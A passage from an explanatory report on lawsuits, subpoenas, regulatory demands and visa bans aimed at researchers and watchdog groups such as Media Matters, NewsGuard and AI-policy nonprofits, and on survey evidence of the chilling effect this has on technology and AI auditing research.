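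Media Matters could therefore file only an ordinary motion to dismiss. It argued that the Texas court had no jurisdiction over it, because it had done none of its work on the article there, and that X had no valid claim. O'Connor rejected both arguments on August 29, 2024. He reasoned that Media Matters had targeted Texas-based advertisers, including AT&T, and so had "fair warning that it may be sued there". On the second argument, he accepted for the time being X's allegation that Media Matters had manipulated the feed to deceive advertisers.

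O'Connor's reasoning on jurisdiction could expose researchers to suits in many places. A report on a widely used product may drive away customers in every state, and the researcher can't easily predict which states a judge will decide the report targeted. Media Matters argued that a publisher can't be sued in a place just because people there can read its website, and courts have often agreed.

### The attempts to move the case

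In January 2025, X gave Media Matters a list of the advertisers it said the article had affected. Media Matters said none was based in Texas, and in March it asked O'Connor to move the case to California. He refused on May 2, mainly because the request came too late. Media Matters had already filed nine other motions, and he suspected it of waiting to see how the case was going. He told X to submit a brief on whether to impose sanctions, and X asked him to make Media Matters pay the cost of opposing the transfer motion, according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*.

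Media Matters asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene before trial, which the court does only in exceptional cases. In July 2025, the Fifth Circuit (2025) threw out O'Connor's refusal to move the case because he had considered only the delay. Judges deciding such a request must weigh eight factors, such as where the evidence is, what it would cost witnesses to attend, and whether local people have an interest in the case. The appeals judges left that analysis to O'Connor, and on September 16 he again refused the transfer, as Koenig (2025) reported in *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*.

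On August 21, 2026, the Fifth Circuit withdrew its 2025 opinion and issued a new one, *In re Media Matters for America* (Graves, 2026), which requires O'Connor to vacate his refusal and analyze the question properly. The new opinion covers the May 2025 refusal but doesn't mention the September one, so it is unclear how much of O'Connor's later analysis survives. He may still keep the case after weighing all eight factors.

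Even if a case is transferred to California, the state's anti-SLAPP law might not apply. After an ordinary transfer for convenience, the new court generally applies the state law that the first court would have applied. This is one reason a plaintiff's first choice of court matters, even if a judge later moves the case.

The court originally scheduled a trial for April 2025, according to CNN's *Elon Musk’s X lawsuit against Media Matters scheduled for trial in April*, but it did not take place then. As of early December 2026, neither a new trial date nor a settlement appears to have been announced.

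### The suits in Ireland and Singapore

X's subsidiaries in Ireland and Singapore also sued Media Matters for defamation over the same reporting, although the article mentioned neither. Musk had called the Texas case "the first of many", and he later said X would sue Media Matters in every country where the group operated. Media Matters operates only from Washington, according to its *Complaint* (2025).

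In both countries, a publisher generally has to prove that a damaging statement was true, while in the United States a company like X has to prove that the statement was false. Neither country requires the company to show that the publisher knew of the error. A judgment from either would be hard to collect in the United States, because a 2010 federal law bars American courts from enforcing most foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. But a defendant still has to pay another set of lawyers to fight the foreign suit or risk losing by default.

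In March 2025, Media Matters sued X in California for breaking the clause in X's terms that sent disputes to San Francisco. It asked the court to stop the foreign suits and award it the legal fees it had spent fighting X elsewhere. X's terms also capped the damages a user could recover at $100. Media Matters called the cap unenforceable because X could sue the same user for millions.

Eslinger (2025) reported in *Media Matters' Delay Irks Judge In X 'Libel Tourism' Case* that the judge was unhappy with Media Matters for waiting more than a year to invoke the clause. He left the Texas case to O'Connor but temporarily blocked the foreign litigation, and in July he refused to lift the block while X appealed (MLex, *X fails to dismiss or transfer Media Matters lawsuit over misinformation*, 2025).

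On December 19, 2025, the Ninth Circuit reversed that order and let the foreign suits proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). According to the text of the decision on FlawCheck, a legal citation service, the judges held that Media Matters had given up any right to enforce the clause against X's foreign affiliates because it had fought the Irish case for over a year without raising the clause. They did not decide whether Media Matters had that right in the first place.

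The lesson for researchers is to raise such a clause immediately, before spending money on other defenses. Doing so will help fewer researchers against X, because X's terms now send most users' disputes to Texas.

### Discovery as a cost

X used discovery to ask who funds Media Matters. The Knight First Amendment Institute reported that X had obtained an order for every donor's name and address, and the institute opposed the order on First Amendment grounds. Donors had particular reason to worry because Musk had publicly said of Media Matters, "Anyone funding that organization, we will pursue them."

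Funding records might help X prove malice if they showed that a donor had paid for a campaign to drive away its advertisers. But the name of a $20 donor from years earlier would not help, and the Supreme Court has recognized since 1958 that forcing a group to reveal its supporters can scare people away from it. The Fifth Circuit suspended the order to disclose donors in October 2024 while it considered an appeal. It has since postponed the appeal until O'Connor decides where the case should be heard, so a temporary ruling has protected the donors for more than two years.

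In April 2025, X also asked O'Connor to order Media Matters to disclose its employees' names, and Media Matters resisted for about a year. Brewer (2026) reported in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* that O'Connor ordered the group on April 23, 2026, to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process.

Editorial records are harder to keep out of a case like this than donor records. X has to prove what Media Matters knew when it published, and drafts and internal messages are the obvious place to look. The Supreme Court held in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) that the First Amendment doesn't shield a newsroom from questions about what it knew. Having to prove a critic's knowledge makes these suits difficult for powerful companies to win, but it also gives them a reason to seek the critic's email. An auditor may be questioned under oath about private messages,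 such as a group-chat joke about finally getting a model to fail.

Discovery also puts pressure on X. In 2024, Media Matters sought Musk's messages and records of how X moderates content. X resisted, and in May 2025 it said Musk should not have to testify because he lacked specific knowledge of the case and was "one of the busiest men on the planet", according to Law360. On July 23, 2026, O'Connor ordered X to produce public posts it had deleted, but not those users had deleted themselves (Mealey's, *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (2026)). Such records may eventually show how often ads appeared next to extremist posts, which neither the article nor X's complaint established. But X can afford years of discovery much more easily than Media Matters can.

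### What the case has cost Media Matters

In February 2024, X added Media Matters' president, Angelo Carusone, as a defendant. That May, Media Matters laid off about a dozen employees, and Carusone blamed "a legal assault on multiple fronts". By March 2025, Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars defending itself in the three countries, but it has not published an exact total.

Media Matters also faced investigations by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, and later by the FTC, so the layoffs can't be attributed to X's lawsuit alone. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much the lawsuit changed what Media Matters published. A federal judge found that it had already begun to hold back its speech, but he attributed this to Missouri's investigation (Techdirt's *Judge Blocks Missouri AG’s Elon-Inspired Censorial Vindictive ‘Investigation’ Into Media Matters* (2024)).

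GARM gave up much sooner, closing in August 2024, the same month X sued it over an alleged advertising boycott. Its parent body, the World Federation of Advertisers, kept fighting the lawsuit until it settled with X in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026).

Media Matters has kept the article up and is still defending itself in court. Even if it wins in Texas, it will probably have to pay most of its own legal bill, because the state's anti-SLAPP law awards fees only to defendants who win an early motion under that law, and federal courts in Texas don't allow that motion.

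## Subpoenas, investigations and government pressure

While X was suing Media Matters, officials in Texas, Missouri and Washington were demanding the group's internal records. They didn't first have to show that it had broken a law. Private companies have a similar power during a lawsuit, when they can subpoena people who aren't part of it. OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics this way in 2025.

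### The Texas and Missouri investigations

On November 18, 2023, two days after the article about ads next to pro-Nazi posts, Musk promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit" against Media Matters. The next day Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump in both his terms, posted on X that fraud was a civil and criminal violation and that there were many conservative state attorneys general. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, replied that his team was looking into the matter. On November 20, the day X sued, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation and called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization". This account comes from *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (Edwards, 2025), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

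Paxton relied on a consumer protection law that prohibits, among other things, disparaging another company's business with false or misleading statements. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. To issue a civil investigative demand under the law, his office only has to believe that someone may have documents relevant to a possible violation. His office asked Media Matters for everything it had written or received since January 2022 about Musk's purchase of X or about Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive. It also asked for a month of communications with X and ten other entities, records of how the group worked and spent its money, and the sources of funding for its reporting on X.

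The attorney general has to go to court to enforce a demand like this. The recipient can refuse and wait for him to do so, or ask a Texas court to narrow the demand, although withholding or destroying documents to avoid complying can be a misdemeanor. Paxton therefore argued that Media Matters had nothing to sue about yet. Media Matters answered with sworn statements that, because of the demand, its reporters were already avoiding stories on political extremism, its editors had changed how they worked, and other journalists and groups were cooperating with it less.

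In 2024 a federal judge in Washington blocked the demand while the case continued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that order on May 30, 2025. Edwards wrote that a retaliatory investigation is a concrete injury in itself, so its target can sue before the state enforces the demand. The court also held that Media Matters could sue Paxton in Washington, where it is based, because he had sent the demand there by FedEx and hired someone to deliver it by hand. A small group that had to sue in the attorney general's home state would face higher costs and perhaps a less sympathetic judge.

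Paxton never disputed that his motive was retaliatory. He contested only whether the court could hear the case and whether Media Matters had met the other requirements for an injunction. He had attacked the group's politics in the press release announcing his investigation, which would have made a denial awkward. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to how courts would treat an official who gives a plausible neutral reason for an investigation.

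The same trial court blocked Missouri's demand in August 2024, and the state's appeal ended in February 2025. Both orders were preliminary. Paxton is leaving office, and his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of his lawsuits (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). That review may not cover the Media Matters investigation, which isn't a lawsuit by Texas.

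### What a retaliation claim requires

The First Amendment prohibits officials from punishing people for protected speech, even by means that would otherwise be lawful. To win a retaliation claim, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the official did something that would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the speech caused the official's action.

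Causation is usually the hardest element to prove. The plaintiff must show that the official would not have acted without the retaliatory motive. Courts start by presuming that agencies act in good faith, and an agency can win by proving that it would have issued the same demand anyway. To block the demand before trial, the plaintiff must also show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge then weighs both sides' interests and the public's.

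Researchers can't bring such claims against private companies like X and OpenAI, however clear the motive.

### The FTC's demand

FTC officials defended the New York University researchers against Facebook in 2021, but the agency took a very different position under President Trump. On May 20, 2025, it sent Media Matters a 16-page demand covering 20 categories of records. The agency wanted everything the group had produced or received in discovery in its litigation with X over ad boycotts, along with its budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources and its communications with 13 other groups that track or rate websites. It also asked for every study Media Matters had done or paid for on social media advertising, with the data and code needed to replicate them.

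Researchers often publish data and code voluntarily, after deciding what to remove to protect sources and volunteers. If an agency demands the material, they may not get to decide what to leave out.

Federal law requires the FTC to state in each demand what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may have broken. The FTC stated neither in its demand to Media Matters. It attached only a general resolution, adopted 16 months before the Media Matters article appeared, that covered any violation of any law the agency enforces. The FTC added an explanation seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued.

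The FTC's theory was that groups like Media Matters had helped advertisers organize illegal boycotts. Any company may decide on its own not to advertise on X, but an agreement among competitors to boycott it can violate antitrust law. The agency had sent similar demands to 16 other organizations.

Media Matters sued the FTC on June 23, 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the agency's demand on August 15, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". Federal courts almost never stop an agency from enforcing a demand before the agency has tried to, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. The FTC appealed and asked to proceed with the demand in the meantime, but the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one on October 23.

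### The judges' disagreement over motive

At that stage the FTC disputed only whether the article had caused the demand. It didn't contest that the article was protected speech and accurate, or that the demand would deter an ordinary person. Those concessions don't resolve X's own lawsuit over whether the article misled readers.

In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a D.C. Circuit majority found enough evidence of retaliation for a preliminary ruling. The FTC's demand was very broad, initially unexplained, and followed two years of lawsuits and investigations over the same article. While seeking to lead the FTC, Andrew Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and said the agency should investigate because "progressives" who were "fighting disinformation" would not give up after the election. He then hired three people who had publicly attacked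 Media Matters, including one who had called it "scum of the earth".

Judge Justin Walker, who dissented, thought the FTC was very likely to win. The article didn't mention the agency and had appeared a year and a half before the investigation. The court had no statement about Media Matters by any FTC decision-maker from before the investigation. Walker thought Ferguson had promised to investigate collusion, not to punish opinions, and had kept that promise. He compared Ferguson with Lina Khan, the previous FTC chair, who had criticized Facebook by name many times before the agency pursued it.

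Walker has a point that officials often take office after saying what they want to investigate, and a rule that treated such statements as proof of bad faith would also help large companies escape regulation. But the comparison with Khan misses some of what made this demand suspicious. The FTC asked about editorial methods and research as well as contacts with advertisers, and it had not told Media Matters what the group might have done wrong. The majority also noted that the agency had not shown that its demands to the other 16 organizations were equally broad. Equally broad demands would be good evidence that the agency hadn't singled out Media Matters for its article.

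The majority limited its ruling, calling the facts "presumably unique" and warning that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles" at trial. An agency head who said nothing in public and gave a short, neutral explanation for a narrower demand would be much harder to stop, whatever the motive.

### How the FTC case ended

The appeals court heard arguments on April 13, 2026. One week later the FTC withdrew the demand and asked to drop its appeal. It had just settled with three advertising agencies over alleged boycotts, and it told the judge that this had "resolved the issues related to Media Matters", The Washington Times (2026) reported. Media Matters suspected the FTC of trying to avoid a damaging decision and at first opposed the dismissal.

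The two sides agreed on May 1 to end the appeal, and Media Matters dismissed its suit on May 4, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The FTC promised never to send the group a substantially similar demand. According to Media Matters (2026), the agency also stated in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation and agreed that any similar future litigation would take place in Washington. Media Matters called the outcome "a complete and total victory".

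Media Matters stopped the FTC's demand in less than three months and ended the threat in less than a year, without handing over the records. But each side paid its own costs, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana notes, and the case ended without a full appeals ruling that other groups could have used. They can cite the October order, but it decided only whether the FTC could enforce its demand while the appeal was pending.

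That same week, the Supreme Court gave nonprofits firmer support. On April 29, in a case brought by First Choice, an anti-abortion pregnancy center, it ruled unanimously that a subpoena for donors' identities had injured the center as soon as it was issued, because it could scare donors away. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the center could therefore go to federal court before any judge had enforced the subpoena. Dreid (2026) reports in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* that Media Matters said the ruling supported its position against the FTC.

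The two groups have little in common politically, which should make the principle harder to dismiss as partisan. It allows a nonprofit to bring its case to court but doesn't determine whether the nonprofit wins. Because the principle concerned donors, a university lab with none to protect would need to show a different injury, such as volunteers or partners who had stopped cooperating.

### Cooperation and indirect pressure

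NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, received an FTC demand on the same day as Media Matters. It cooperated at first, handing over more than 41,000 pages and taking part in at least ten working sessions, but the agency's staff kept asking for more. The Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates sites for disinformation risk, received a demand for 29 categories of documents going back to its founding in 2018. Both eventually sued, and the FTC withdrew both demands in April 2026.

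The settlement with the advertising agencies may hurt these groups more than the demands did. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, it prohibits the agencies from steering advertisers' money based on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard sells ratings of roughly that kind, so the FTC restricted some of NewsGuard's potential customers without having to prove anything against the company. NewsGuard has also taken its dispute to the D.C. Circuit. Judges there asked its lawyer what harm the investigation and an FTC merger settlement in the advertising industry had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

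An agency could put similar pressure on AI auditors through the companies that hire them. Antitrust enforcers need the power to restrain advertisers that collude, even when a ratings company loses business as a result. But this settlement is troubling because it refers to the content of the ratings.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Either side in such a case can subpoena outsiders who may have relevant evidence. At least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

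Most of the recipients were advocates or watchdogs rather than people who test models. Encode campaigns for AI regulation and helped draft SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. The Midas Project monitors AI companies' conduct. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* also names the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Ekō. Of these groups, the Future of Life Institute comes closest to auditing, because it grades AI companies on safety.

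According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode in early August, one to the group and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home. Calvin said the company wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. It also asked who funded Encode and whether the group had communicated with Musk. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics.

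Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI had subpoenaed all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston wrote that if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said the subpoena arrived while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve OpenAI's restructuring, which his group had criticized.

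Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied any intimidation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes him as saying that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard, and that the company had not opposed SB 53 but only suggested ways to harmonize it with other standards.

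OpenAI's question about Musk was fair. Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the restructuring, and Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute a decade earlier. If a rival was secretly paying for a campaign against the company, the court might well want to know. But the requests went much further than the question required. They covered Encode's emails with lawmakers about a transparency bill, which would reveal far more about Encode's political strategy than about its funding.

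Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected publicly. According to The Decoder, he wrote that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but warned against tactics that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

A person who receives a subpoena like this can object in writing. The company then has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the judge must protect people outside the lawsuit from undue burden. Calvin wrote on X that he had refused to hand over his private communications and that OpenAI had not replied. Objecting is much cheaper than defending a lawsuit, but it still takes a lawyer, and Encode had one on staff.

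A subpoena can harm its recipient even if they never hand over any documents. The Midas Project had trouble getting insurance after it was subpoenaed. To an insurer, a subpoena from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars makes a costly legal dispute look more likely, even if the recipient isn't accused of anything. For a small group that publishes criticism of large companies, losing coverage could be a more serious problem than the document request.

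### Congress and the Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied how false claims and abuse spread online. During the 2020 election, it helped run a project that tracked false claims about voting and reported some posts to social media platforms. Republicans in Congress accused the observatory of helping the government censor Americans. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford in 2023, and America First Legal, a group founded by Stephen Miller, backed a lawsuit against the university and its researchers.

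The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left that November. In June 2024, after Stanford let several staff members' contracts expire, news outlets reported that the university was winding the observatory down. Stanford denied dismantling the observatory and said that its work on child safety and other work would continue. The university had reportedly spent millions of dollars on legal costs by then, but the observatory's founding grants were also running out, so political pressure may not have been the only cause.

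A suit like the ones Media Matters won would have done little to stop the committee, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from being questioned in court about their legislative work. In 1975 the Supreme Court relied on that protection when it refused to block a Senate subcommittee's subpoena for an antiwar group's bank records, even though the group said the subpoena was meant to punish its speech. A researcher who refuses to comply with a congressional subpoena risks a contempt charge.

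The critics had a reason for concern besides disliking the findings. The project's staff had contacts with federal officials and asked platforms to look at particular posts, so they were taking part in content moderation as well as studying it. Walker's dissent in the FTC case explains why this alarmed conservatives. Federal officials had pressed platforms to remove supposed misinformation about COVID-19, including posts suggesting that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, a theory the FBI now considers probably correct. By Walker's count, all seven judges and justices who reached the merits of a suit over that pressure thought officials had violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court's majority threw the suit out in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

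Those judges, however, ruled on what officials did and did not decide whether a university may report a post. Anyone can tell a platform that a post breaks its rules, and the platform can ignore them. By the project's own count, platforms labeled, removed or restricted about a third of the links it reported. Congress had good reason to ask whether officials had used researchers to do what the government could not do itself, but it could have investigated that without demanding so much from the researchers.

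### Visa bans

On December 23, 2025, the State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Imran Ahmed, chief executive of CCDH, the nonprofit X had sued over its report on hate speech. Another was Clare Melford, who leads the Global Disinformation Index and was already fighting the FTC. The others were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

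Ahmed is British but is a permanent resident of the United States, so he risked deportation rather than just a canceled trip. He sued, and on December 25 a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

Ahmed's residency put him in a much stronger position in court than the others, because judges rarely review a decision to refuse a visa to someone abroad. In such cases, the government can also more easily argue that it acted for foreign policy reasons rather than because of a person's opinions. That argument is strongest for Breton, who as a commissioner had helped enforce European rules against American companies, and weaker for the head of a nonprofit that publishes reports and cannot compel platforms to act. AI auditing relies heavily on researchers from other countries, so immigration status could become a serious weakness for the field.

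### Pressure on AI testing

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. The decision followed findings by researchers at Amazon, and officials attacked an outside expert who had assessed those findings. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its researchers were less independent of the company than a university team would be. The expert was closer to an independent auditor, who may be asked to judge evidence that a government has already used or wants to use.

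The expert would probably have no legal claim over the criticism alone. Officials have their own right to argue, and in 2022 the Supreme Court held that a public college's board had not violated the First Amendment by censuring one of its members. That case involved an elected politician, who can be expected to tolerate more criticism than a private expert. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Court held that a New York official could criticize the group but could not threaten insurers to make them stop doing business with it. By the same reasoning, officials may call an AI expert biased or incompetent, but they may not threaten a university's funding to get that expert fired.

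Public criticism can still affect someone whose work depends on government contracts or on access to a company's models. But experts who assess evidence for a major government decision should expect strong disagreement, and officials who think an assessment is wrong should say so. Those officials would do better to identify the mistake than to attack the person, because other experts can then check who was right.

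Some critics go further and argue that AI evaluators are repeating the partisanship these critics see in disinformation research. Evaluators have to decide which answers count as harmful, biased or false, and they may share political assumptions that they don't notice. For example, a chatbot test written in 2020 might have marked a model down for calling the laboratory-leak theory of COVID-19's origin plausible.

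This is a reasonable objection to tests of misinformation and political bias, but it is much weaker against many safety tests. An evaluator's party doesn't affect whether a model gives working instructions for a weapon, or deletes files after its user has told it not to. Evaluators can answer the objection better by publishing their scoring rules, where that is safe, so people with different politics can repeat the test. Even a partisan evaluator has the right to publish. In the Media Matters cases, the courts protected a group that openly describes its mission as correcting conservative misinformation.

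## How far the threats deter research

Some researchers carry on after a company or an official acts against them. Facebook closed Laura Edelson's account in 2021, and by 2026 she was testing Instagram's child safety features. Others drop a project. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful work because they fear the consequences. The effect is hard to measure because researchers rarely report the studies they decided not to do.

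Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and accounts of them often conflate three problems. Researchers may lose access to a product or its data, hold back because they fear a lawsuit, or lose funding and institutional support. These problems need different solutions. A final ruling for CCDH might reassure people who fear a suit from X, but it wouldn't restore Twitter's free data feed.

### Loss of access

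The best-known figures, from September 2023, come from a survey about X that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) conducted at the request of Reuters. It covered 167 academic and civil society researchers. X had announced the end of free API access that February and sued CCDH in July. Respondents reported 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, according to Silicon UK's *Study: More Than 100 Research Projects Affected By X Changes*. Of the 167 respondents, 104 (62%) said they feared that X would sue them.

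The project figures also add up to 104, apparently by coincidence, so the two results are easy to confuse. Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* attributes most of the changes to fear of being sued, while Columbia Journalism Review's *What Happened to Academic Research on Twitter?* (2023) attributes them to the new API charges. The second account fits the published figures better, because they show that lost access disrupted many studies and that many researchers feared X, but not how many studies stopped because of that fear.

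Some of the 104 projects continued on other platforms, and the stalled ones could have resumed. The survey also can't show what share of all research on X was affected. CITR exists to defend independent researchers, and researchers who had lost data had more reason to respond to its survey.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) has since surveyed its members about AI. In its *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), 72% of the independent AI researchers who responded called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier. The announcement gives only the percentage, not the number of people. Secrecy is a serious obstacle to research, but a developer can keep its training data from everyone without retaliating against anyone, so the 72% figure is weak evidence about threats.

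No survey seems to have asked AI auditors how often the risk of a lawsuit or a ban stopped them from running a test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used interviews to find out what prevents people from running the evaluations they want to run, but that is a much broader question.

### Fear of lawsuits

The best evidence about fear of lawsuits comes from security researchers, whose search for flaws in software and devices resembles red teaming.

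For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues emailed 1,369 people who had posted to security mailing lists and received 110 usable responses. To avoid leading the respondents, they asked about legal concerns alongside four other reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of computing equipment. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a particular product. Strong agreement was 1.5 times as common for legal concerns as for the other reasons.

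About half of the respondents had feared legal action at some point, 22% had received a legal threat, and only two had been sued. This fear can be reasonable even though lawsuits were rare, because one suit can be ruinous and there would probably be more suits if researchers didn't avoid the companies most likely to bring them.

The 38% figure is only a rough guide. A quarter of respondents who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a product, so some must have understood the questions differently. The survey also came before *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, both of which reduced the risk of prosecution.

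Security researchers were still receiving threats years later. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. About half said that they or their employer had received a legal threat. That is more than twice the 22% in the earlier survey, but it doesn't show that threats have doubled, because the earlier survey asked only about threats to the researchers themselves. Doe and Whittaker also advertised theirs as a survey about threats, which probably attracted people who had received them.

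Of the people who received legal threats, 63% did not retract or change their work. Among researchers threatened by criminals, 85% did not, even though some had received death threats. The groups were small, at roughly 60 and 30 people, and the first also included journalists. If the difference is real, legal threats are more likely than threats from criminals to change published work. One possible reason is that a company clearly can sue, whereas only six of the 25 people who received threats of violence considered them credible. Some respondents also said that their employer had decided to retract the work.

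Fear of legal action can also change what researchers do with their findings. In 2016 a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, surveyed 414 security researchers. Just over half worked independently, according to CyberScoop. Sixty percent said the threat of legal action was a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% generally coordinated with companies in some way. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* reported NTIA's conclusion that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se" but may change how researchers disclose what they find.

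Some researchers find security flaws and keep them secret for fear of legal trouble. In a study described on Lawfare, anonymous participants spoke of this "stockpiling" and of abandoning projects. One respondent to the 2017 survey had "sat on a vuln for a decade". A count of canceled studies would miss cases of stockpiling because the research took place. But the company never learned about the flaw, and a hacker who broke into the researcher's files could have used it.

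### Loss of money and institutional support

Much less evidence exists on money and institutional support. Some of Doe and Whittaker's respondents retracted work because their employer didn't want to risk a lawsuit, and others because they had no employer or lawyer to defend them. One news outlet retracted a story to avoid having to reveal its source in court.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues encountered the problem while recruiting for a second study, in which researchers would email companies to ask permission to test their products. Three researchers agreed to help and then withdrew. Two of them feared retribution from companies that they or their staff dealt with regularly, and some of their projects depended on company money. Two people are a tiny sample, but their withdrawal is evidence of what researchers did as well as what they said they feared. Their reasons also suggest that a company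 can deter researchers without threatening them if it funds their other work.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) says funding is the pressure its members face most consistently. It blames cuts by the US government and says private foundations also fear lawsuits and other threats from the Trump administration. It adds that the remaining funders, many with close ties to Silicon Valley, prefer research on speculative long-term dangers to research on present harms such as discrimination. CITR is looking for funding itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of how foundations spend their money. If it is right, auditors who test chatbots for bias would find it harder to raise money than those who test for catastrophic risks.

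Not all lost funding is retaliation. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* found that 8% of surveyed academics said they had personally had a federal grant canceled in 2025. That figure covers many fields unrelated to technology companies. On insurance, there is little public evidence beyond the Midas Project's account of its difficulties after OpenAI subpoenaed it.

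### Who bears the risk

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues describe a system of "legal haves and have-nots". For their second study, they recruited two academics and two independent researchers, who asked 75 companies for permission to test a consumer product. Companies approved 13 of the academics' 33 requests and two of the independents' 20. These counts exclude companies that may never have received the request and exchanges that the team ended itself. Most companies never answered the independents.

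Each group had only two researchers, and the two academics had published more than 150 papers between them, so the companies may have been responding to individual reputations rather than to affiliation. But if a university's name does matter, the people with the least legal protection are also the least likely to get permission. Four of the 15 companies that gave permission wanted editorial control over the published results.

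University staff can usually turn to the university's lawyers, but those lawyers represent the university, which may prefer to drop the study. A doctoral student has less influence over that decision and can lose years of work if the study is dropped. Freelancers can decide for themselves whether to continue, but they may have to pay for their own defense. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, self-employed and employed researchers were about equally likely to have consulted a lawyer after a legal threat, so freelancers don't seem to have more trouble getting initial advice.

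Small nonprofits differ mainly in how long they can afford to fight legal threats. AlgorithmWatch gave up its Instagram project before Facebook had filed anything, while Media Matters has spent millions on litigation and kept its article online. A nonprofit with few donors may be unable to pay for both its legal defense and new research.

Researchers who aren't US citizens also risk losing their right to live or travel in the country. After the State Department imposed visa bans on Imran Ahmed and four other Europeans, CITR challenged the policy behind them. In July 2026, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues (*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, 2026). In November the court clarified that the suspension also covers a paragraph of the policy that the two sides had disputed, according to the docket on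 the Knight First Amendment Institute's page on the case.

The ruling describes changes in behavior in more detail than any of the surveys. Noncitizen members living in the United States skipped CITR's 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared that officials wouldn't let them back in. Several members asked CITR to remove their names from its website. CITR stopped holding events in the United States and split its annual summit into two gatherings, one there and one abroad, at an extra cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

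Most of this evidence comes from sworn statements by CITR and its members, who wanted to win the case. The government dismissed it as "ipse dixit anxiety", meaning that it rested only on CITR's word. The judge disagreed because the government had already acted against the leaders of two member organizations and said it was ready to add more names. His ruling was preliminary, and it concerned fear of deportation, so it is little evidence of how lawsuits by companies affect research.

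The harm to an individual career can be hard to see from outside. *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026) describes an early-career computer scientist, given the pseudonym Blake, who studies online safety. Blake was about to look for a job in a field where employers value international talks, but stayed home and changed research topics. Someone comparing candidates later would see only a thinner record. Matias also cites a representative January 2026 survey of US scientists, in which 36% had abandoned plans for at least one project because they feared negative consequences. The survey wasn't specific to technology research, but its sample was much better than any in the studies of technology researchers.

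### Why the true number is unknown

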